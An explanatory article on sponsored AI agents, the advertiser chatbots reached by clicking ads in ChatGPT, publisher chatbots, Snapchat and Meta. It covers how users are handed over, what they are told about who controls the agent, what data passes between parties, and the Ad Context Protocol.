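# Sponsored AI agents: how chat assistants hand users to a seller's chatbot, and what the user is told

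## What a sponsored agent is

A sponsored agent is an advertiser's chatbot that people reach by clicking an ad inside a different chatbot. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to American users of its free plan and its low-cost Go plan in February 2026. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and by the end of August the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The ads normally opened the advertiser's website, but in September OpenAI started testing ads that open a conversation instead, which it introduced as Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*.

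Suppose someone who needs a new mattress tells a chat assistant that they sleep on their side, have a sore lower back and a partner who overheats, and can spend about $900. The assistant explains how foam differs from springs, suggests a medium firmness and advises buying from a shop with a long trial period. Below the answer is a card from a mattress company, marked "Sponsored". When the shopper clicks it, a new chat opens, and a chatbot greets them on the company's behalf and asks what position they sleep in. A few messages later, it recommends one of the company's own models at $1,100, explains why the cheaper one would not suit a sore back, and links to the checkout. Everything the chatbot says may be true, but it has not mentioned that another company sells something similar for $800, and the mattress company had no reason to set it up to do so.

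The *assistant* here is the general-purpose chatbot the shopper came to for help, and the *platform* is the company that runs it and sells the advertising, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The mattress company's chatbot is a *brand agent*, which speaks for one business and follows that business's instructions. A Sponsored Agent, with capitals, is OpenAI's name for a brand agent that opens from an ad in ChatGPT. The *handoff* is the moment the shopper stops talking to the assistant and starts talking to the brand agent. The original conversation stays with the assistant, though the word "handoff" may suggest otherwise. OpenAI promises in its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, that an advertiser sees only the messages a user sends to it directly. That would explain why the mattress chatbot has to ask about sleeping positions the shopper has already described to the assistant.

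A *principal* is the party on whose behalf an agent acts. An estate agent selling a house may be friendly and informative to viewers, but the agent's principal is the owner. The brand agent's principal is the mattress company. The assistant's principal is less clear. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes answers as "optimized based on what's most helpful to you", which would make the user the principal, but the platform that trains the assistant also earns money from the cards under its answers. Platforms try to resolve this by promising *answer independence*, meaning that advertisers cannot affect what the assistant itself says. If the platform keeps that promise, payments from mattress companies have not influenced the assistant's advice about foam and springs.

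### Beside the answer, inside it, or after it

The phrase "AI advertising" covers arrangements that have little in common, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different ones.

The simplest kind of advertising in a chat assistant is an ad beside an answer. ChatGPT's ordinary ads are labeled and appear below the response, and OpenAI runs them on systems separate from the chat model. By default, ChatGPT cannot see which ad the user is looking at, so a user who wants its opinion has to share the ad through a menu. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) surveyed what the large platforms had documented by May 2026. It found that Microsoft's Copilot also puts ads below the answer and adds a line explaining how the ad connects to the conversation. Google places ads above, below and in some countries within its AI Overviews,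 the generated summaries on its search pages. Even an ad within a summary counts as an ad beside an answer, because the paid part is separate enough for a reader to identify and for the platform to label.

Paid influence inside an answer has no such edges. The assistant itself might name the company's mattress in its advice because the company had paid for the mention. More quietly, it might dwell on the advantages of foam because a foam manufacturer had paid for that emphasis, without naming any product at all. Qiu and Mei define the influence as a difference between two probabilities:

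P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the promoted product, u the user's preferences and c the context, such as the conversation so far. do(π) means that someone has intervened in how the system produces its answer, and do(∅) means that nobody has. Suppose the assistant would recommend the company's mattress in 10 out of 100 conversations like the shopper's without payment, and in 30 out of 100 with it. The influence is then 20 percentage points. This is hard to measure in practice because the shopper sees only one answer, and never the one that would have appeared without the payment.

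Researchers have designed auctions for selling this kind of influence, some of which operate on single tokens, the word fragments from which a language model builds its text. Qiu and Mei knew of no working product whose public documentation disclosed an open auction for placing sponsored content in generated text. Paid influence inside answers was therefore mostly a worry about the future when they wrote, although companies could have had arrangements they did not disclose.

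A handoff to a brand agent is another case, and it is already in use. The platform can keep its promise that the assistant's answers are free of commercial influence, and the next thing the shopper reads can still be entirely sales talk, because the promise doesn't cover the brand agent's replies. Qiu and Mei rank commercial influence from easiest to hardest to observe, starting with open product mentions, then the framing of information, the steering of people's next actions, and the slow shaping of their preferences. The sponsored card that starts a handoff is among the easiest to observe. The chat that follows can also contain framing and steering, and the company that wants them writes the brand agent's instructions.

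A sponsored agent has one advantage for the shopper over paid influence inside an answer. The assistant's original advice is still in its own conversation, and the shopper can go back and ask whether the $1,100 model is worth the money. This only helps shoppers who have noticed that the assistant and the seller's agent are different speakers.

Handoffs also occur outside ChatGPT. AdExchanger's *Brands Can Now Deploy Their Own Agents Inside Publisher Chatbots* describes a product from the company Dappier for news sites and other publishers. A reader chatting with a site's chatbot about an article sees a sponsored prompt among the messages. Clicking it opens a new conversation with a brand agent. Here the site's chatbot is the assistant that hands the reader over, though it draws mainly on the site's own articles.

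Sponsored Agents can be confused with "agentic ads", the consultancy BCG's term for sponsored options that come up while an AI agent plans or buys something for the user. That agent is at least supposed to work for the shopper, while a Sponsored Agent works for the seller.

### Why opening a chat differs from opening a website

Someone who clicks an ad that opens a website sees plenty of evidence of where they are. The address changes, and the page has a logo, a menu, products with prices and perhaps a basket. Most people have years of practice in recognising an online shop, and they read its claims as a seller's claims.

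A chat gives the shopper far fewer signs of having moved to a seller. The shopper types into a similar box and gets back similar paragraphs. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type* (2026) relayed a report by Juozas Kaziukėnas, who had found the format in OpenAI's tools for advertisers in July, before its launch. He reported that the business agents used the same underlying technology as custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions. A mattress company's agent built that way could easily sound like the assistant the shopper had just left. Kaziukėnas had not yet seen a live ad, however, and the product OpenAI later tested does signal the change. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the conversation is labelled, "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers"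 and separate from the one the user began. These cues are weaker than those of arriving at a shop, and they depend on how the platform chooses to design the chat.

The other difference is that a brand agent can ask questions. A product page gives roughly the same information to everyone who opens it, and visitors have to find the part that applies to them. A brand agent can learn that the shopper has a sore back and talk about support, or that their partner overheats and talk about a cooling cover instead. Human salespeople do the same, and customers often value it, but a customer in a mattress shop knows whose shop they are in. Many companies also have a chatbot on their own website, where the visitor has gone to the company's site before the conversation starts. With a handoff, the visit to the site may come last. In OpenAI's description, the user explains what matters to them, asks follow-up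 questions and follows a link to the business's site when ready to go further.

People may also bring a habit of openness to a sponsored agent. In *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, an essay for the NAI, a self-regulatory body in the advertising industry, Snyder points out that chatbots ask clarifying questions and draw out context, which encourages users to share more as a conversation goes on. Snyder was writing about assistants in general. Some of the habit seems likely to persist after users click through, but that needs evidence.

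Two older ideas from the study of advertising and interfaces help describe what can go wrong. *Native advertising* is advertising made to look like the content around it, such as a paid article set in a newspaper's typeface. Marketers use the word "native" as praise. A manager at Lilly Broadcasting, one of the publishers using Dappier, told AdExchanger that the ads feel "less like an ad" and more like "part of the experience". Two weeks before it announced Sponsored Agents, OpenAI wrote of letting businesses "interact with consumers in more native ways". A brand agent in a chat window is almost inherently native advertising, because it takes the form of the conversation around it. It need not deceive anyone if it is well labelled.

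A *dark pattern* is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not make if properly informed and free to choose. Examples would be a link back to the assistant in pale grey type at the foot of the screen, or a bright timer counting down to the end of a mattress discount that never ends. A native ad can be a dark pattern, but a clearly marked one may not mislead anyone. Some dark patterns have nothing to do with advertising, such as hiding the button for cancelling a subscription.

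### Telling people it is a machine, and telling them who pays

Disclosure is the usual remedy for confusion about advertising, but with a brand agent there are two facts to disclose, and a notice can disclose either without the other. *AI disclosure* means telling users that they are talking to a machine. *Sponsor disclosure* means telling them that a business paid for the message or controls the speaker.

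Suppose the mattress company's chat opens under the words "You are chatting with an AI assistant". This is complete as AI disclosure but nearly useless to the shopper, who has been talking to an AI assistant for ten minutes and has no reason to think that anything has changed. If anything, the notice makes the two assistants look more alike. The shopper needs to know that this one acts for a mattress company. On the company's own website, visitors already know whose site they are on, but they may wonder whether "Sophie from the sleep team" is a person.

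A chat can also be labeled as sponsored without disclosing that the agent is an AI. A shopper who sees the heading "Sponsored: talk to our mattress experts" may think they are chatting with a member of staff. That could affect how much they trust a claim of personal experience, or how awkward they feel about leaving.

Sponsor disclosures can also be misread, because a company can pay for a message without controlling the speaker. Listeners are used to podcasts in which a company sponsors the programme but the host still decides what to say about everything else. Someone who understands a "sponsored" chatbot in the same way might think the mattress company has paid for a place in the conversation while the assistant goes on giving its own views. "This chatbot works for the mattress company" would be harder to misread. Snyder proposes testing whether users who meet sponsored content understand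 that it is sponsored, which is stricter than checking that a disclosure is present. A handoff would pass this test if the shopper, asked halfway through, could say who was recommending the $1,100 mattress.

### The case for and against

Supporters of brand agents say that a chat can explain some products better than an ordinary ad can. Eric White, who founded the baby monitor company Miku and was an early user of Dappier's format, told AdExchanger that a banner or short video cannot convey what a contact-free monitor is, whereas a live chat lets parents do their "homework in real time". BCG makes a similar argument about insurance, health care and other purchases that need explaining, where it thinks advertising could work as "guided decision support". The mattress company knows its own products better than the assistant does. It can tell the shopper within a minute whether the cover comes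 off for washing and whether delivery includes taking the old mattress away, which saves searching a website. The shopper also chooses whether to click. White reports that about half of the people who engage with Miku's agent click through to a purchase page, which suggests that they found the chat somewhat useful. But these people were already interested enough in baby monitors to start the chat, and the figure comes with no comparison group.

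Critics argue that shoppers confide in the assistant because it seems to be on their side, and that they still feel this trust when they reach the brand agent. Snyder, who broadly supports advertising in chatbots, says a chatbot appears to act as an adviser, an expert or even a confidant. Before OpenAI's first ads appeared, the US senator Edward Markey warned the company in a letter that advertising on ChatGPT could deceive users and "play upon their emotional connection with the chatbot". On this view, the click is weaker evidence of consent than supporters think, because a user can agree to hear more about a mattress without agreeing to change advisers. OpenAI would presumably reply that it labels the chat, keeps it separate from the original conversation and tells users that an ad is not an endorsement. White said Miku's agent "is like an advocate for us", and few critics would object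 to a company having an advocate as long as customers know they are talking to one.

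## How current products move a user from the assistant to a brand's agent

OpenAI was thinking about conversational ads before ChatGPT carried any ads. When it announced its plan to sell advertising, it noted that conversational interfaces allow for more than static messages and links, Digiday reported. In July 2026 Kaziukėnas, who is outside OpenAI, described the tools advertisers would use to build an agent, and in September OpenAI described what users would see. Most of what is known about the tools still comes from Kaziukėnas, and most of what is known about the user's view still comes from OpenAI.

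### Building the seller's agent

Kaziukėnas found the tools under a new campaign type called "Agent" in Ads Manager, the website where businesses set up their ChatGPT ads. By his account, which Search Engine Roundtable reprinted, an advertiser builds and launches an agent in three steps:

1. OpenAI's software reads the business's website and compiles a *business profile*, with common customer questions, support information and general background.
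2. The advertiser creates an agent that follows written instructions and uses the profile as context. The advertiser can also give it product feeds, tools for looking up data, and forms for collecting contact details.
3. The advertiser launches a campaign whose ads point to the agent instead of a web address.

The mattress company's profile would come from its pages on materials, returns and delivery, and the agent could use it to answer whether a cover is washable. The $1,100 price would come from a product feed, a file that lists each product with details such as its price. Data tools would provide facts that change by the hour, such as the next available delivery slot in the shopper's town. The data tools Kaziukėnas saw use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting chatbots to outside databases and software. The company could use a lead form to ask a hesitant shopper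 for an email address and follow up later.

The company uses the instructions to set how its agent sells. It might instruct the agent to ask about sleeping position first, bring up the premium range with anyone who mentions back pain, or pass complaints to the support team. The instructions probably also determine how the agent handles competitors. If the agents are built like custom GPTs, the underlying model's training data will have included a good deal about rival mattresses, even though the company's feed lists only its own. An agent that never mentions the $800 alternative may therefore still have information about it.

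Because the profile is generated automatically, a small business could have an agent without writing much. But the agent could also repeat errors from the business's website. If an old page still lists a 200-night trial that the company has cut to 100, the agent may tell users the trial lasts 200 nights.

MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* suggested that these agents could also book appointments, troubleshoot, and identify serious customers before they visit a website. The tools seem to allow these uses, but the article based its suggestion on a list of features. OpenAI had opened the new campaign type to selected advertisers, and a Search Engine Roundtable reporter who looked in Ads Manager found only the standard and product-feed types.

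### From the answer to the agent

The user first gets an ordinary answer from ChatGPT. A separate advertising system, not the assistant, then chooses an ad to go below it, such as the mattress card. According to OpenAI, this system considers the topic and intent of the current conversation, the ad's text and landing page, and the advertiser's own hints about where the ad belongs. If the user has left personalisation on, it can also use signals from elsewhere in ChatGPT, including past chats. When several ads qualify, their order depends on factors including relevance and each advertiser's bid.

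OpenAI tells advertisers that an ordinary ad consists of the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a landing page. In an agent campaign, clicking the ad opens a separate, labelled chat instead of the landing page, and the user reaches the advertiser's site only by following a link in that chat.

OpenAI's own demonstration starts with a recipe question and leads to a meal-kit seller. In the mattress example, the shopper had already decided to buy a mattress, so the seller only had to argue for a particular one. Someone who asks how to cook a dish may not want to buy anything except ingredients. The ad introduces the idea of a purchase, and the agent then has to persuade the user to buy a meal kit at all, as well as to choose its brand. A user could find that useful, particularly on a busy evening, but it is further from what they asked.

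OpenAI's ad rules should prevent handoffs in some conversations. The company does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, or in temporary chats, which ChatGPT keeps out of its memory. It also says that ads are not eligible to appear near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. The mattress shopper who mentions a sore back is presumably still asking a shopping question, but OpenAI's help page gives no rule for such mixed cases.

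OpenAI is the source for this sequence, and MarTech noted in its report on the July tools that few people had observed the user's side. The agents OpenAI began testing in September are probably the ones advertisers could build in July, since both open from an ad and speak for a business, but OpenAI may have changed parts of the design in between. The July tools included lead-capture forms, whereas the launch description that Schwartz quotes ends with a link to the business's website and does not mention forms. It matters whether the live agents have them, because a user who fills in a form gives the business a way to contact them without leaving ChatGPT.

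### The test since September

A week after the launch, OpenAI was still testing the format with some American advertisers, according to 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, a report for the South Korean news site iNews24. An industry source told the site that OpenAI's strategy was to turn users' questions and comparisons into places to advertise. There has been little news of the test since.

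Ordinary ads in ChatGPT have spread much faster than Sponsored Agents. More than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by 21 October, and the latest expansion brought the number of countries to 89, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI announced the test of Sponsored Agents for selected advertisers in one of those countries, so most people who see an ad in ChatGPT still see one that opens a website.

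OpenAI has also been taking over some of the ad writing. 최 reported that it was introducing tools to adapt an ad's wording to the conversation and translate it into the user's language. A month later, MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) described automated changes to headlines, images and destination links, and predicted that some advertisers would be uncomfortable with them. If OpenAI applies these tools to ads that open agents, it could end up writing the line that persuades a user to leave its own assistant. For example, after the shopper mentions a partner who overheats, the mattress card might offer "cooler nights for two". This would not break OpenAI's promise of answer independence, because the assistant's answer would be the same. But a card that responds to what the shopper has just said could easily look like part of the assistant's advice.

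The October version of OpenAI's *Frequently asked questions* for advertisers still described the ad business as a beta and warned that formats could change. It did not mention agent campaigns, and it said no performance benchmarks existed yet for any type of campaign. It is therefore unclear, at least outside OpenAI, whether Sponsored Agents sell more than ordinary ChatGPT ads.

### A suggested question on a news site

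Sponsored Conversations, Dappier's format for publishers' chatbots, is the most similar to OpenAI's because it also begins in a conversation with an assistant. The sponsored prompt is a suggested question that leads to a brand agent, which Dappier says "answers as the advertiser's brand".

With Dappier, the reader clicks a question rather than a card with a company's name and picture, as in ChatGPT. The reader has probably clicked a similar question below the article to start talking to the publisher's chatbot, but this one both asks for information and switches the reader to the brand's agent. How easily readers notice the switch would depend on how Dappier and the publisher mark the question.

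Under Dappier's instructions for developers, the brand supplies a persona, sources of knowledge, the look of the chat window and a button that links to its own page. AdExchanger reports that the source for Miku, a baby monitor company, was just a link to its website. The brand must also provide at least three sponsored questions to draw readers into the chat and at least six follow-up questions for them to click. A reader who only clicks suggestions could therefore go through a whole conversation in which the brand wrote every question. A baby monitor company might well suggest "How does it work without a wearable?" but has no reason to suggest "Which other brands do this for less?", so readers would have to think of that question and type it themselves.

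Advertisers choose where these sponsored questions appear by keyword, and cannot target readers by location, device or audience. Dappier advises them to include the product's category, its uses and related topics as well as the brand's name, because it says someone searching for the brand "is already converted". AdExchanger reports that the question a reader sees comes from the company that won the automated auction for the site's banner space. The advertiser adds tracking code to its banner campaign, and Dappier uses that code to match the campaign with the right questions.

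A marketer's own AI agent can now do most of the setup by sending Dappier a single request that creates the brand agent, the campaign and the chat window. The campaign starts paused, and Dappier has to review and activate it before readers see it. The advertiser can later replace the suggested questions but not the persona or the knowledge sources.

Dappier also sells the same agent as a stand-alone ad, a tall interactive banner that can appear on websites with no chatbot of their own. The reader talks to the brand's agent from the first message, so there is no handoff from an assistant and no earlier advice to confuse with the seller's.

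The number of people who reach a brand agent through a publisher's chatbot may be quite small for now. Lilly Broadcasting told AdExchanger that about 5% of its readers had engaged with its chatbot since March. Only some chatbot users will see a sponsored question, and fewer will click it. Miku's click-through figure, from a few weeks of testing, describes the few who got that far.

### Brand agents among friends and in social feeds

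Snapchat began offering AI Sponsored Snaps in April 2026. These place a brand's agent in the app's Chat tab, where people message their friends. Tech Edition's *Snapchat introduces sponsored AI agents to bring conversational advertising into chat* describes a light grey "Ad" label next to the company's name. A user who opens the conversation can ask questions as they would with any other chatbot.

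The first advertiser was Experian, a company best known for credit reports. Its agent gives advice on saving money and improving a credit score. Someone might ask a general assistant for the same advice, but Experian's agent also directs people to loans and credit cards, and a new loan may or may not be a good idea for a person trying to save money.

Unlike the mattress example, no assistant hands the user to the Experian agent. The user reaches it from a list of chats with people they know. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, sees this as the attraction. Its chief business officer, Ajit Mohan, said the opportunity lay in "designing formats that feel native to how people already talk". Snapchat users are also used to talking to a chatbot there. Snap says that more than half a billion people have exchanged messages with its own chatbot, My AI, since it launched three years earlier. Users who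 assume that chatbots in Snapchat belong to the app could mistake Experian's agent for one of Snap's, although its name and grey label are meant to prevent that.

The advertising technology company Smartly provides some clients with ads on Meta's platforms that open a separate window, where a shopping agent asks questions and tailors its recommendations. Smartly became an OpenAI partner while ChatGPT's ads were still being piloted. Its chief executive, Laura Desmond, said then that OpenAI could eventually adopt a similar format, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future*. The format of Sponsored Agents is much like Smartly's, although it is unclear whether Smartly had any role in them.

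Smartly says the chat ads it sells drive five times more sales than Meta's basic ads. The figure could refer to sales per viewer, per click or per dollar spent. Smartly's clients may also have used chat ads for products that suit the format and put more work into those campaigns. A fair test would show the two kinds of ad to randomly chosen groups of people, for the same product and with the same budget, and compare sales.

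If OpenAI publishes sales figures for Sponsored Agents, it will be unclear whether the conversations themselves increased sales. EMARKETER cites a claim by Criteo, an advertising company working with OpenAI, that visitors from chatbots already buy at 1.5 times the rate of visitors from other referring sites. A Sponsored Agent could therefore produce more sales than a typical web ad because people in ChatGPT are closer to buying. Comparing the agent with an ordinary ChatGPT ad for the same product would isolate the effect of the conversation.

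Google has several products that resemble a handoff to a brand's agent. Search Engine Roundtable noted in July that Google had announced business agents before OpenAI did. In October, Google seemed to be giving more companies access to AI-powered messaging on their business profiles, the listings that appear in Search and Maps, according to *Google Business Profiles AI-Powered Messaging* (Schwartz, 2026). A person who messages a business from its own listing has already chosen that business, much like a visitor to its website. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode To 10+ Countries, Adds Multiturn Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that Google also launched "multiturn ads" in the United States in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. An ad can accompany a conversation over several turns without involving a seller's agent, so these ads are not necessarily handoffs. Google's Gemini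 assistant may be next to carry ads. Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, found plans for ads based on users' conversations in a Google DeepMind job listing.

### The formats compared

The table covers the four products in which an ad or a sponsored message opens a conversation with a brand agent.

| | Sponsored Agents (ChatGPT) | Sponsored Conversations (Dappier) | AI Sponsored Snaps (Snapchat) | Smartly's chat ads (Meta) |
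|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the move | The user, after an ad appears below an answer | The reader, after a sponsored question appears in a publisher's chatbot | The user, after a brand appears in the Chat tab | The user, after seeing an ad |
| What the user clicks | An ad card | A suggested question | The brand's entry in the Chat tab | The ad |
| Where the chat opens | New conversation inside ChatGPT | New conversation inside the publisher's chat window | Conversation inside Snapchat | Separate chat window |
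| Label | On both the ad and the conversation | Brand's own look in the chat; wording of any ad label not stated | Light grey "Ad" next to the company's name | Not stated |
| Who supplies the model | Apparently OpenAI, as with custom GPTs | Dappier builds the agent; model not stated | Not stated | Smartly provides the agent; model not stated |
| Way back | The original conversation, which stays separate | The publisher's page, which the reader never leaves | The Chat tab | Presumably by closing the window |

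In all four products, the user moves to the brand's agent by clicking, and no assistant decides on its own to send them there. Only ChatGPT and Dappier put an assistant before the brand's agent, so only their users could carry trust over from one to the other, as critics fear. ChatGPT's case is more complicated because the same company appears to supply the technology for both the assistant and the brand's agent.

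### How often the advertiser is in the answer

Someone who sees a mattress company's card directly below the assistant's advice might assume that the assistant recommends the company. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026) offers a rough check on this. Seer, a marketing agency, runs ChatGPT ads for clients and tracks ChatGPT's answers to questions that matter to them. In July 2026, when ads started to appear in its tracking data, Seer counted how often the advertiser also appeared in the answer above the ad. Across 3,697 ads, the advertiser appeared in the answer 5.4% of the time, and ChatGPT cited it as a source 3.3% of the time.

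On these figures, a user who mistook the ad for the assistant's recommendation would be wrong about 19 times out of 20. Sometimes the ad directly opposes the answer. In one case Seer found, a user asked about a particular brand, and the ad below the answer asked whether they were looking beyond that brand and suggested a competitor. A user who clicked such an ad and reached a brand agent would be talking to a rival's agent instead of one from the company they had asked about.

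An advertiser may be absent from an answer because the answer names no companies, as an explanation of foam and springs might not, so its absence does not mean that ChatGPT rated it poorly. Seer does not report how many answers named any companies. The low overlap also does not prove that OpenAI is keeping its promise of answer independence, because it does not show what the answers would have been without the advertising.

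The count has some weaknesses. Seer calls the 3,697 both ads and unique advertisers, while its breakdown by industry implies about 51,000 ad appearances, so it is unclear what the 5.4% is a percentage of. A few heavy advertisers could also affect the result a lot. The questions came from Seer's clients, and business software accounted for 21.7% of the appearances, against 6.1% for consumer goods and retail. The data covered only about two weeks. Seer also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it advises companies both on buying ads and on getting into ChatGPT's answers. Still, a first count, with data up to 9 July, gave a similar 5.0%, and the true figure would have to be many times higher before users could safely read an ad as a recommendation.

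Seer also scored how well each ad fitted the answer above it, from 1 to 5. It classed 38% of the ads as on topic, 58% as in a neighbouring category and 4% as having no meaningful connection. Seer describes the fit as improving because irrelevant ads have become rarer, but the on-topic share has also fallen from 50% to 38%, and the average score from 3.39 to 3.29. About 43% of the ads appeared with questions that Seer classed as seeking awareness or advice, which come well before a purchase. OpenAI's recipe example seems fairly typical in this respect.

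All these ads predate the test of Sponsored Agents. If advertisers use agents in the same way, many handoffs will take people to a company the assistant never mentioned, selling something close to what they asked about. Some of those companies will be comparison sites. Sites such as BestMoney and Top10 placed 11.6% of the ads Seer saw, and their ads tended to be more relevant than brands' own ads. A comparison site's agent would work for the site, and such sites commonly earn commissions from the companies they list, though a shopper might expect the agent to be neutral.

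## What information passes between the two agents

Under OpenAI's rules, a mattress company's Sponsored Agent should receive none of the details a shopper has already given ChatGPT, such as a sore back, a partner who overheats and a $900 budget, though the shopper might expect it to have them. The seller's information therefore depends mostly on what the shopper types. Other companies have drawn up an open standard, the Ad Context Protocol, that lets an assistant tell the brand agent what the user wants, which makes the seller's information depend much more on what the platform passes on.

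### OpenAI's data rules

OpenAI uses much more information to choose an ad than it gives to the advertiser. It can use the current conversation and the user's general location and language. With personalisation on, it can also use past chats, saved memories, and the user's record of clicking or hiding ads. A separate switch excludes only the past chats and memories. OpenAI can use the current conversation even with personalisation off, so the mattress shopper would probably still see a mattress card.

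Ads Manager gives advertisers totals for an ad's appearances, clicks, cost and conversions, which are purchases, sign-ups or other results the advertiser wants. OpenAI says that advertisers never receive a user's chats, memories, name, email address, precise location or IP address. The mattress company might learn that its card appeared 4,000 times on Tuesday and got 60 clicks, but not that one of the clicks came from someone with a sore back.

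The exception is the messages that a user sends the advertiser directly. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention Sponsored Agents when it states this rule, but its example, a user asking questions while deciding on a purchase, fits them well. The rule limits what the seller can see but doesn't explain how the seller sees it. The mattress company might get a log of every chat, or only the details its agent needs to look something up. If the shopper asks about delivery, the agent would presumably send a postcode to the company's own system. The help page also sets no deadline for the company to delete the messages, whereas OpenAI removes its own ads data within 30 days of a user deleting it.

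OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* (2026) limit what a company can do with data afterwards. An advertiser may use OpenAI's reports only to measure its campaign, and may not combine them with other data in a way that identifies anyone. Unless OpenAI agrees in writing, the advertiser also may not use the reports, or other data it collects in connection with the advertising, to build profiles or audience segments that relate to OpenAI's users. Read broadly, this would stop the mattress company from keeping a list of ChatGPT users with bad backs. But the clause does not mention agents or their chats, and a company that sells someone a mattress has to keep that customer's details. It is unclear when such a customer record would count as a forbidden profile.

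If the live agents have lead forms, a shopper who enters an email address could let the company connect that address with everything they typed. The lead generation rule in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) requires businesses that pass customers on to other companies to disclose that role prominently before they collect personal information. A mattress comparison site would have to tell the shopper that another business will supply the mattress. The rule doesn't cover a manufacturer selling its own mattresses, so it doesn't require the manufacturer to explain what it will do with an email address.

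OpenAI also keeps ads, and therefore handoffs, out of some conversations. Its policy of 20 November lists sensitive health conditions affecting the user or someone close to them, serious mental distress, grief, loneliness, unstable housing, serious financial hardship and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The policy covers mixed cases in more detail than the help page. OpenAI considers whether the sensitive subject is central to the conversation and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation, and a passing reference does not necessarily rule out ads. Ads would probably be allowed in a conversation about mattresses that mentions a sore back, but probably not in one about sleeping after spinal surgery, even if the user also asked which mattress to buy.

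These placement rules decide where an ad may appear, and they don't obviously apply to what the user says after clicking it. The shopper might tell the mattress agent about the surgery, or say they need a single bed because of a divorce. OpenAI would not have placed an ad in a conversation about either subject, but the user is now having one with an advertiser. The policy has no rule on whether the agent must then stop selling or the company must discard the message.

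Data also passes from sellers to OpenAI. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* mentions two tools for this: a pixel, which is code on the advertiser's website, and a Conversions API, through which the advertiser's servers can report purchases and other results. OpenAI uses these reports to measure campaigns and choose more relevant ads. OpenAI, whose assistant gave the shopper independent advice about foam and springs, may therefore learn that they bought the $1,100 model. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*, the policy does not specify which categories of purchase data OpenAI receives.

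### The Ad Context Protocol

The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) is an open standard that lets AI agents from different companies buy and sell advertising. Scope3, Yahoo, PubMatic and three other advertising technology companies introduced it in October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Ad tech industry debates agentic AI protocol amid transparency concerns*. AdCP is now a project of the trade association AgenticAdvertising.Org, which gives equal votes to brands, agencies, publishers and technology providers but has no voting class for users. Version 3.0 added *Sponsored Intelligence*, the part of the standard for conversations with brand agents.

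Sponsored Intelligence calls the assistant's side the *host*. The host communicates with the brand agent through four calls, each consisting of a request from the host and a reply from the seller's system. The reference for AdCP's software development kit (AdCP, 2026) lists what the calls carry.

The host uses `si_get_offering` to check on an offer before it hands the user over. It must identify the offer, and it can add a description of the user's intent and ask for matching products. The seller replies whether the offer is available, and can also return products and a token, a code that identifies this enquiry and expires after a set time. The host doesn't send the user's identity at this stage, but it could send "side sleeper with a sore back, up to $900" as the intent before the user has clicked on anything.

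The host opens the chat by calling `si_initiate_session`. The request must now include the user's intent and an object describing their identity. The host can add the token from the earlier enquiry, the campaign that paid for the ad and the placement where it appeared. The token would let the seller connect the earlier enquiry, which had no identity attached, with the person now in the chat. The seller returns a session ID, and the two sides can agree on which features the chat will support. Intent is plain text, so a host could write a short phrase or summarise most of the conversation. The request also has an optional `context` field, but AdCP has the same field in calls for billing and campaign reports, so its designers probably did not mean it to carry what the user said.

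Each turn of the chat goes through `si_send_message`. The host sends the session ID with the user's message or their response to something on the screen. The seller's system returns the agent's reply, which can include product cards and buttons, and it can signal that the user is ready for the next step. Because the host relays every message, it could keep its own copy. But SkillsMP's *build-si-agent*, a copy of AdCP's guide for developers, makes the brand agent responsible for the transcript. According to the guide, most sellers will store full transcripts in their own databases.

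The host ends the chat with `si_terminate_session` and must give one of five reasons:

- `user_exit`: the user left.
- `session_timeout`: the session ran out of time.
- `host_terminated`: the host ended the conversation.
- `handoff_complete`: the conversation came to a natural end without a checkout.
- `handoff_transaction`: the user is going on to buy something.

"Handoff" in these names means the user leaving the brand agent, not arriving at it. For a transaction, the seller returns a checkout link, a checkout token and an expiry time. The host then manages the checkout through the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), a separate standard for purchases through AI agents. A shopper who found the mattress company through an assistant may therefore pay through the assistant too. The list has no code for a user who withdraws consent or starts talking about something sensitive. A host that ended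 the chat for either reason would have to use a general code and put any explanation in an optional field.

*Identity consent* is the user's permission for the host to tell the seller who they are. AdCP's guide makes the host responsible for getting this consent and for handling the checkout, and the seller's software can keep a record of the consent for the rest of the session. The guide doesn't explain how the host should ask or what happens if the user refuses. The host must always send the identity object, but the software reference doesn't list what the object contains. It might hold only a random code or a note that the user declined, rather than a name.

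AdCP is less clear about what anyone must tell the user. Scope3's *AI-Native Advertising Surfaces* says the standard covers disclosure requirements, but Scope3 hopes to profit from the market the paper promotes. None of the fields in the reference for the four calls is obviously a sponsor disclosure, and the guide for building brand agents doesn't mention a duty to disclose. AdCP does have an error code for ad formats that can't show a disclosure the advertiser's brief requires, so its designers have considered disclosure for conventional ads. A developer working from the guide and the reference would know that the host handles consent, but not what either side must tell a user about who controls the chat.

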